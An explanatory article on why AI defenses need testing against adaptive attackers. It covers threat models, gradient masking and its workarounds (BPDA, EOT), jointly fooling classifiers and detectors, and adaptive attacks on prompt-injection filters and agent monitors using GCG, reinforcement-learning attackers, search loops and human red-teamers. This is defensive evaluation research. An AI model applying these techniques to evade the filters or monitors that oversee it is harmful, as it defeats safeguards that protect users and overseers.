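# Adaptive Attackers and Attack-Family Overlap in the Evaluation of AI Defenses

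## Why a defense must face an attacker built to break it

In machine-learning security, a defense is any measure meant to make a model or its outputs resist an attacker, such as a filter, a training method, a prompt, or a watermark. Researchers judge a defense by attacking it, and the value of the result depends on the attack they choose. An adaptive attack is one designed or modified with knowledge of the defense being tested. Specialists have held since at least 2018 that a defense that has not faced such an attack cannot credibly be called robust, but many published evaluations still rely on lists of old attacks.

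An email assistant might read a user's messages, draft replies, book meetings and open files. Anyone who emails the user can put text in front of the assistant, including an instruction to forward the user's documents to a stranger. When an attacker hides malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Suppose the company behind the assistant installs a filter, a smaller model that screens each incoming message for hidden instructions and holds back the ones it flags. The filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. The attack success rate describes the whole system and is the share of attempted goals that the attacker achieves under a stated budget.

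### Static, generic and adaptive attacks on one filter

The easiest test uses a static attack, a fixed set of inputs collected before the filter existed or without regard to it. The company downloads a few hundred known injections, runs them through the filter and counts how many it blocks.

A generic attack, in which the tester runs an off-the-shelf algorithm unchanged, takes more work. One common choice, GCG, appends a short string to a request and alters the string step by step until the language model complies. The search doesn't account for the filter, so it may produce the kind of odd-looking text that a filter easily catches.

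An adaptive attacker first asks what makes the filter flag a message. If the filter reacts to commanding language, the attacker words the instruction as routine office business. If it returns a score, the attacker tries many wordings and keeps those that lower the score while the assistant still obeys. The search algorithm may well be the one that failed in the generic test, with the filter now included in its objective. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that the unmodified version proves little because researchers tuned existing attacks and their settings against existing defenses, and there is a good chance that those attacks work badly, or not at all, against a new one.

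### The best tested attack gives only a lower bound

The argument is short in symbols. Let $D$ be the defense, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks that the rules of the test allow, and $s(a, D)$ the success rate of attack $a$ against $D$. A defender who expects a determined opponent cares about the worst case:

$$S^*(D) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a, D).$$

No tester can run every attack in $\mathcal{A}$. The tester runs some finite selection $T$ from it, and the best result in a selection cannot exceed the best result in the whole set:

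$$\max_{a \in T} s(a, D) \le S^*(D).$$

Sampling error aside, then, the highest success rate in a paper is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and so an upper bound on the defense's robustness. A stronger attack can raise this lower bound, but no number of failed attacks can reduce $S^*(D)$.

For image classifiers Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as an expected worst-case loss. The attacker may replace an input $x$ by any $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$, and the measure averages the worst outcome over the data:

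$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right].$$

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each example across all attacks before they average. Suppose that one attack achieves 30 of 100 goals and a second achieves 30 different ones. Each has a success rate of 30 percent, but an attacker who can try both achieves 60 of the goals. A table that lists each attack's average separately does not show the combined rate of 60 percent.

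An example with invented numbers shows how far the bound can be from the true value. Suppose the filter flags any message that contains one of 200 phrases the developer copied from a public collection of injections. The developer first tests it on the 200 injections from that same collection. The filter then faces a generic algorithm that keeps the original wording and appends optimized characters. Finally, it faces an attacker who has learned how it works and rewrites each instruction without the listed phrases.

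| Attack | Goals attempted | Achieved without the filter | Achieved with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static list | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Generic algorithm | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| Adaptive rewriting | 50 | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |

The filter is worthless against anyone who knows about the phrase list, but a paper that stopped at the second row could report that it cut attack success from 80 percent to zero. More static tests of the same sort would not help. Zero successes in 200 independent trials put the true rate below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the 200, and an attacker can use attacks from elsewhere.

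The same reasoning applies when nobody expects a malicious opponent. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the difference, but an opponent who deliberately searches for the failure may find it.

Measured gaps are smaller than the one in the invented example but still large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of several prompt-injection defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Some of the defenses that let through the fewest static attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. The static figure comes from 420 attacked cases and the adaptive one from a 40-case "vulnerable subset", so part of the gap may reflect the choice of cases rather than the strength of the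 attack, though it would be hard to explain the whole gap that way.

Only a proof can put an upper bound on attack success. For some classifiers, researchers can certify that no permitted change to a given input alters the output. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they exist, but note that a certificate covers only the specific examples it was computed for. In 2019 the certified margins were also far smaller than the apparent robustness of the best uncertified defenses. For a filter on free text, it is hard even to state what such a proof should show, because there is no agreed measure of a "small" change to an email. Most defenses must therefore be judged by the lower bound that actual attacks establish, and by how hard someone worked to raise it.

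### What a threat model has to settle

Everything above depends on $\mathcal{A}$, the set of attacks the threat model permits. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues observe, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could overwrite the model.

The attacker's goal must be defined more precisely than "make the system fail", because an attacker may want any error or one particular error. Makers of malware want a scanner to pass a malicious program as harmless, and have little use for a scanner that flags a harmless program as malicious. An attacker targeting the email filter needs a message to get past the filter and the assistant to then carry out the instruction in it. If the message is so heavily disguised that the assistant ignores it, the attack fails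 even though the filter let it through.

Access concerns what the attacker can observe and touch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the three levels that are now usual:

- White-box access: the attacker has the model's parameters, sees its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output.
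- Black-box access with scores: the attacker can only send queries, but receives probabilities or confidence values in return.
- Black-box access to outputs only: the attacker sees the generated text or the final decision, and nothing else.

An attacker with more access can do everything an attacker with less access can, so true worst-case robustness at the first level implies robustness at the other two, but not the reverse. This implication applies to $S^*$, though, and a test gives only a lower bound on $S^*$. A white-box attack can fail for technical reasons where a cruder black-box attack succeeds, which is why Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to try both.

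For a deployed product, it is easy to misjudge the attacker's level of access. A stranger who emails the assistant may never learn whether the filter flagged the message, which seems like even less access than the third level. But if the company took its filter from a public repository, the stranger can download a copy, test messages against it with full access, and send only the one that worked.

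An attacker's budget includes queries, computing time, human effort and the number of attempts per goal. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. They would accept a defense that relies on real computational hardness, as encryption does, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Other researchers dispute how large a budget an evaluator should grant. A success rate is hard to interpret without a stated budget, because a 5 percent success rate after one attempt per goal indicates a much weaker filter than the same rate after ten thousand attempts.

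A threat model also limits which attacks count against a defense. If a paper claims that its defense is robust to changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, a critic who succeeds with another kind of change has found something useful but, by the rule of Carlini and colleagues, has not broken the defense. Referees can reject an attack that exceeds the stated limits, and they can also ask whether such narrow limits describe any attacker that a user of the system should worry about.

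### Kerckhoffs's principle

The field has a firm convention about what to assume an attacker knows. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, even in black-box settings. The evaluator assumes that the attacker knows the design of the defense, regardless of what the attacker can query. Knowledge is separate from access, so an attacker may know that a filter is a fine-tuned classifier, and what sort of data it was trained on, without having its parameters.

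The principle allows a defense to keep some secrets, as cryptography does with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The phrase list in the invented filter meets neither condition, because each blocked message reveals a little of the list and a leak would force the developer to build a new filter.

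Some papers have tried to avoid the question by assuming an attacker who doesn't know that any defense exists. Carlini and another researcher used this "zero-knowledge" setting in 2017, but only to show that certain defenses failed even against such an attacker. By 2019 they regretted not saying so plainly and asked others to stop citing their paper in support of the setting.

### How the expectation formed

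The convention of testing defenses against adaptive attacks came out of repeated failures. From about 2016, researchers proposed many defenses for image classifiers, and others broke them, often within months and with variants of known attacks. In 2018, Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* made actively attacking one's own defense the first and most important requirement, and described weak evaluation as a fault of the whole field. Guidelines published in 2019 turned this advice into a method. They call defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider an evaluation that stops there to be of very limited use. Researchers adopted the terminology faster than the practice. By 2020, critics had circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although their authors had all attempted adaptive attacks.

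The field then lost much of this progress when it turned to language models. Nasr and colleagues report that researchers testing defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that draw forbidden content out of a model) and prompt injections went back to fixed lists of prompts that had worked on an earlier model, or ran generic algorithms with little compute. They judge adaptive evaluation to be worse for language models than it was for image classifiers a decade before.

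Carelessness only partly explains why defenders don't test against strong adaptive attacks. On images, a simple program that follows gradients can find strong attacks with little computation. This is harder with text, because words are discrete and a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that attack goals have become vaguer, since "harmful" has no formal definition, and that attackers may prompt or even retrain a model in almost any way. As a result, attacks are now improvised and depend on people, and defenders cannot automatically search for the strong adaptive ones.

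Peer review did not reliably catch flawed defenses. In 2024, Carlini's *yet another broken defense* described a paper that a top conference had accepted with a bug in it. When Carlini reported the bug, the authors changed the defense. He found a bug in the new version, and they announced another fix without enough detail for anyone to evaluate it.

The demand for adaptive evaluation returned in January 2025, when a NIST technical blog stated that evaluations of agent hijacking "need to be adaptive", because a new system may resist the attacks used in earlier evaluations and still have weaknesses of its own that real attackers will probe. In October, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defenses, most with attack success rates above 90 percent. By June 2026 the demand extended to newer defenses that leave the language model unchanged and check the actions an agent tries to take. *Adaptive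 Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them in which the attacker knows the security policy, optimizes text against the deployed monitor, forges origin labels where it can influence them, and tries to talk the user into approving a harmful step. The protocol also measures how much useful work the agent still completes, since a monitor that blocks everything would get a perfect security score.

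### What venues and standards bodies ask for

Formal conference rules require less than this history would suggest. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer-security conferences, asks that every machine-learning paper submitted for 2027 include a threat model covering the envisioned attackers, the exposed parts of the system, and the generality and practicality of the attack. Its guidance for such papers does not mention adaptive attacks. The 2027 call for papers of the NDSS Symposium, another leading venue, has no rule on threat models or adaptive attacks. USENIX included the twelve-defense study by Nasr and colleagues in its 2026 program, so the community values such work, but a paper can meet the written requirements with a good threat model and a static test.

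Two other rules help indirectly. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to share code and data at submission or explain why they cannot. This matters because rebuilding a defense can take longer than attacking it. Carlini and colleagues mention that, for one well-known set of breaks, the rebuilding took five times as long as the attacks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes a short meta-review with each accepted paper that lists the committee's remaining concerns, so a referee who doubts an evaluation can put that doubt on record.

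*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the standards body NIST, supplies a vocabulary for describing attacks and mitigations. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026), a repository of AI policies, the paper's taxonomy covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. In January 2026 NIST published a request for information on the security of AI agents in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. But MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the agency was still building its evaluation methods and wanted to know how companies measure such security.

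For now, the obligation falls mostly on individual referees. They can use the 2019 checklist to check whether the threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defense, whether the attacks were run against the complete system, and whether the adaptive attacks did better than all the others. The checklist comes with a warning against applying it mechanically, because a worthless defense could satisfy every item.

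### What fixed test sets are good for

Static tests are still useful, partly because they are cheap to run. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents, has 629 security cases, and a developer can run all of them after every change. By contrast, in the configuration that Nasr and colleagues cite, GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize one suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled human attackers cost even more, and they differ in ability.

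Static tests also allow comparison. If two filters face the same 629 inputs, a difference in their scores has a clear, if narrow, meaning. Adaptive tests generally don't allow this, because each defense faces its own attack. Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures do not rank the defenses, since the benchmarks differ too. But a static comparison holds only for the listed attacks, and the filter that scores better on those attacks may be the easier one to break.

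A fixed set of known attacks is perhaps most useful for regression testing. When a developer has closed a hole, the set can show whether the next version reopens it. It can also rule out weak defenses, because a filter that misses well-known injections can be rejected without testing it against more elaborate attacks. Some real attackers do copy old prompts, and Nasr and colleagues, despite their criticism, grant that filters have practical value against such unsophisticated attempts. A company that wants to stop these attempts can measure its progress with a static list, provided that it calls the result a detection rate on known attacks and makes no claim about attackers who have read the filter's documentation.

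## Building an attack on a defended classifier

Researchers first developed adaptive attacks on image classifiers, where the methods are easiest to follow because an attacker can find a harmful input using calculus. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most of the results below come from two collections of small images, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 color pictures of ten kinds of object). On CIFAR-10, a common threat model lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range, about 0.031, which is hard to see. Papers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower number.

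### Gradient descent on an input

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the true label. An attacker with white-box access leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The attacker is guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$. The usual algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step, perhaps a few hundred times:

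$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true label. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj moves any pixel that has passed the permitted limit back to it.

Another common attack, C&W, looks for the smallest change to an image $x$ that makes the network assign it to a target class chosen by the attacker. It minimizes $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls as the network favors the target class more. The attacker searches for a value of $c$ large enough to change the label but not so large that the image changes more than necessary. The attack computes $\ell$ from the logits, the raw class scores that the network produces before converting them to probabilities.

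### Gradient masking

PGD relies on useful gradients to find adversarial examples. A defense causes gradient masking when it deprives the attacker of these gradients, intentionally or not. Carlini and colleagues point out that a gradient-based attack may then fail even though the classifier has as many adversarial examples as before.

An invented example with a two-pixel image, $x = (0.52, 0.43)$, illustrates the problem. The defense rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The classifier computes the score $4u_1 - 3u_2 - 0.4$ from the rounded values $u$ and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The rounded image is $(0.5, 0.4)$, so the score is 0.4 and the label is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.08.

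Changing the first pixel from 0.52 to 0.521 has no effect because both values round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD never changes the input, and a careless tester reports perfect robustness.

The attacker can fix this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Without rounding, the gradient of the score is $(4, -3)$, so the attacker should lower the first pixel and raise the second. With steps of 0.03, the attack runs as follows.

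| Step | Pixels | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0.43) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.4 | cat |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.46) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | cat |
| 2 | (0.46, 0.49) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | cat |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.51) | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.3 | dog |

At step 3 both pixels reach the 0.08 limit. Without rounding, the classifier would give these pixel values a score of −0.17, so here the rounding only hid the gradient. An attacker who could only query the defended classifier for scores would find the same direction by trying larger changes. Moving the first pixel up and down by 0.05 gives rounded values of 0.6 and 0.5 and scores that differ by 0.4, which is a slope of 4.

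In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns output close to its input, the attacker treats $g$ as the identity in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Otherwise, the attacker replaces $g$ in that pass with a smooth function that resembles it. The forward pass must still use the real $g$. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, their attacks on two defenses became many times weaker or stopped working.

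Randomness calls for another remedy. If a defense resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker instead averages gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $f_{r_j}$ is the classifier under the $j$th of $m$ draws, the averaged gradient is

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x), y\big).$$

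The averaging has to happen at every step. One later defense blended each image with random others. Its developers tested it by running several attacks to completion separately and then averaging the resulting images, which helps little if each attack is weak.

Athalye and colleagues used these tools on nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within each original paper's threat model. Four of the breaks show which remedy works against which obstacle.

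| Defense | Obstacle | Remedy | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones) | No gradient | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones, and similar transformations | No gradient, and randomness | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
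| PixelDefend (moves the image toward a more probable one) | Gradients vanish in a very long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed the resizing defense had dismissed an attack over more of the randomness as "computationally impossible". The partly broken defense, Defense-GAN, kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST.

The two defenses that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The better-known version kept 47 percent accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it. A defense that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding scored 80 percent in its developers' tests but fell to 30 percent under Athalye and colleagues' attack. It did worse than adversarial training alone because its developers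 had trained it against an attack that the encoding weakened.

### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Some defenders leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. The attacker then needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The attacker can combine both requirements into a joint objective and optimize it with gradient descent.

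Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used such objectives against ten detectors from seven papers. Let the classifier have $N$ classes with logits $Z_F(x)_i$, and let the detector's output $Z_D(x)$ be positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

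Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. The extra class then has a logit of 12 if the detector outputs 0.5, so $G$ chooses it, but a logit of only 4 if the detector outputs −0.5, so $G$ chooses an ordinary class. An image that makes $G$ choose the target class has therefore also passed the detector. The multiplication also keeps the extra class's logit on roughly the same scale as the others, so a single value of $c$ can balance the terms of the C&W attack. Against one detector built as a second neural network, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image tested, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

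The same recipe failed against a detector that randomly switched off parts of the network and flagged images whose labels varied from run to run. The detector still caught 60 percent of the attacks, so an evaluator who stopped at this first joint objective would have reported that it worked fairly well. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which depends on probabilities that range over several orders of magnitude, so that no value of $c$ worked. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomized network and added up their losses to find an image that every version would assign to the target class. An image that gets the same label from every version also has low uncertainty. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, though on MNIST it required changes that people might begin to notice.

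Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against attackers who didn't know about it, attackers who knew its method but not its trained parameters, and attackers who knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than in their original tests even against attackers who didn't know about them, because the C&W attack was stronger than the attacks used in those tests. One detector that had caught 99 percent of simple attacks caught only 81 percent of C&W images, while flagging 28 percent of harmless ones. Against attackers with full knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

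Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained the defender's network on one half and the attacker's copy on the other, and found that 98 percent of attacks on the copy also fooled the defender's network. They also found that one statistical detector had seemed to work because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference the detector relied on disappeared.

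### From reading the paper to a working attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no defense papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. As mentioned earlier, they circumvented all thirteen conference defenses they examined. They chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, so this result doesn't estimate how often published defenses fail. Their paper is more useful for its method. Earlier papers had mostly shown the final, successful attack, while Tramèr and colleagues recorded how they developed each one, including attempts that failed.

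Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, then read the code, which sometimes differed from the paper or included details it left out. One defense combined many networks through error-correcting codes. Its implementation took logarithms of values it had just squeezed between 0 and 1, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The researchers removed those operations, changed the loss and ran the attack several times against each wrong label. Accuracy fell from 57 percent to under 5 percent.

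Reading about the defense should produce specific hypotheses that a quick experiment can test. One defense used three networks and scored each class by summing four terms. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that some terms mattered more than others, measured them, and found that only one made much difference. An attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5 percent.

Choosing the objective takes the most thought. Raising it should always bring the attacker closer to success, a property that Tramèr and colleagues call consistency. One defense had a detector $h_i$ for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its authors attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attack can do this by raising all the scores equally, and then the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues picked a wrong class $t$ and maximized

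$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x')$$

until $t$ was ahead, then raised $h_t$ further so that the defense would not reject the image for low confidence. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the defense set to reject 5 percent of harmless images, its accuracy fell from 55 to 37 percent.

Imitating ordinary images sometimes works better than adding a penalty for detection. Another detector flagged images whose logits shifted too much under random noise. It caught both PGD images, which the classifier tends to label with unusual confidence, and C&W images, which lie unusually close to the boundary between two labels. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and minimized $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between its logits and those of the attack image $x'$. The classifier mislabeled every attack image, and the detection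 rate fell from the reported 71.4 percent to 17 percent, then to zero once the attack also averaged over the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack that could work and adding parts only when it fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. The original evaluation of one detector used an attack objective with four terms, which an optimizer is unlikely to satisfy all at once. The successful attack made an image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then searched the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed the detector's checks. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without the detector flagging anything.

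The evaluator then uses each failed attack to design the next one, and at some point has to stop. A defense called ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35 percent, and averaging over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the underlying classifier without the reconstruction step and could not get its accuracy below 10 percent. They concluded that the training had made the classifier itself slightly robust and that a better attack on the full defense would not reduce accuracy much further.

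### Two of the thirteen in detail

k-Winners-Take-All keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values survive, so the loss is flat over very small regions and jumps between them. The authors of this defense intended it to make gradients useless. They tested gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from new starting points, and also made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and tried them on the original. The version with adversarial training kept 50.0 percent accuracy.

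The defense's designers had not tried attacks that query the defended network itself for scores or labels. They considered transferring adversarial examples from a separate copy of the network the strongest black-box test, but two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, and examples often fail to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, saw that the loss jumped around instead of falling steadily, and plotted it near a few images. At each step of their final attack, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16 percent, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defense.

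The other case involved no masking. The defense trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong labels, so that one altered image would be less likely to fool them all. The original evaluation used a long list of attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and ran for only ten steps. It reported 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.01 on each change. Tramèr and colleagues mainly changed the attack by running it for enough steps to converge.

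| Change to the attack, each added to the one before | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The attack in the last two rows starts from a heavily altered, mislabeled image and moves back toward the original while keeping the wrong label. None of these changes required insight into how the ensemble worked, and a standard set of well-tuned attacks could probably have found most of the weakness.

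### What AutoAttack settled for image classifiers

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps and check progress at intervals. When progress is poor, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far.

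One of the two also replaces the usual loss. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain. A developer can multiply every logit by 100 without changing a single label, and the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein use a ratio that such scaling doesn't affect. For a correctly labeled image whose three highest logits are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, in that order, the ratio is

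$$-\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

The loss rises to zero as the score of the highest-scoring wrong label approaches that of the true label. The remaining attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random trials. Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and, on all but one, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Accuracy was also lower in all nine randomized cases. Using a mixture of attacks mattered because each of the four did far worse than the best one on at least one model, by up to 89 points for PGD with cross-entropy. Several defenses claimed to have record robustness were weaker than plain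 adversarial training from 2018.

AutoAttack gave the field a common minimum test that authors cannot weaken by choosing poor settings, and it made results comparable. By late 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

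The second figure is needed because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples that a tailored attack finds. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5 percent, while the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16 percent under almost the same perturbation limit. The two teams may have tested different trained copies of the defense, but that would hardly explain such a large gap. AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks defeated completely. It cannot be run directly on a classifier with a separate detector because it has no objective for evading the detector. Croce and Hein also had to modify it for randomized defenses by averaging 20 gradients per step and leaving out FAB, so an evaluator must first notice that a defense is randomized.

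In the terms used earlier, AutoAttack is a very good generic attack, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum. Tramèr and colleagues add that one can build a weak defense to stop any fixed attack, and they conclude that no automated tool can replace attacks designed by hand.

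## Building an attack on a defended language model

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the model's developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants the malicious text and the user is innocent. This difference affects how testers measure success. They can check whether an injection made the agent carry out the attacker's action, such as sending a file to the wrong address, but someone must judge whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that the usual keyword checks and model judges can be subjective and inconsistent.

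### Why text is harder to search than pixels

An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by a tiny amount and measure how the loss changes. A language model reads tokens, so the attacker can replace "send" with "forward" but can't move a thousandth of the way between them. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the attacker can still compute a gradient. But a small step along the gradient almost always ends at numbers that match no token. The attacker must then jump to a real token, which may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect.

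GCG, the generic algorithm mentioned earlier, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It appends a suffix $x$ to a request $q$ and looks for the suffix that minimizes

$$-\log p(y \mid q \oplus x),$$

where $y$ is the opening of a compliant answer and $\oplus$ joins two texts. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising tokens for every position in the suffix. It draws a batch of single-token changes from those lists, runs the model on each changed suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows two million single-token changes, and the common setting tries 512 of them per step.

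### The loop that most attacks share

According to Nasr and colleagues, most adaptive attacks on language models repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method of producing new ones. An attacker facing the email filter described earlier might propose eight wordings of one instruction. Suppose the filter stops six of them, the assistant ignores the seventh, and the eighth makes the assistant draft the malicious email but not send it. The attacker keeps the eighth wording and bases the next batch on it.

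Nasr and colleagues built four versions of this loop. The gradient version, GCG, needs white-box access. They used it against only one defense because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable.

The reinforcement-learning version trains a language model to write attacks. In each session, this attacker model sends a text to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample, or 160 exchanges, and used the scores to update the attacker model's weights. They chose an attacker model without safety training and gave it the methodology section of the paper behind each defense it attacked. The method needs no gradients from the target, but for several defenses the score included the probability that the target assigned to the desired words, which an attacker who sees only outputs cannot observe.

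Reinforcement learning fails when every attempt gets the same score. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, tested a published attack called PISmith, but the reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defense, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues saw uniformly low scores at the start of one of their own attacks, but their attacker then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. They also found that an attacker model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, so a rising score doesn't always mean a better attack.

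The search version doesn't change the attacker model's weights. The attacker, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of past attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would reduce the method to random guessing. The program groups past attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that one early success doesn't displace other ideas. The search can work from the system's outputs alone and used at most 800 queries per scenario. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied greatly from run to run. Nasr and colleagues noticed no attack strategy that was new to the literature.

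Nasr and colleagues recruited human attackers through an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their injections. They didn't know which defense was in place, or whether there was one. People can draw on experience and invent a pretext that suits the scenario, but they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

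### Eight agent defenses, each with its own attack

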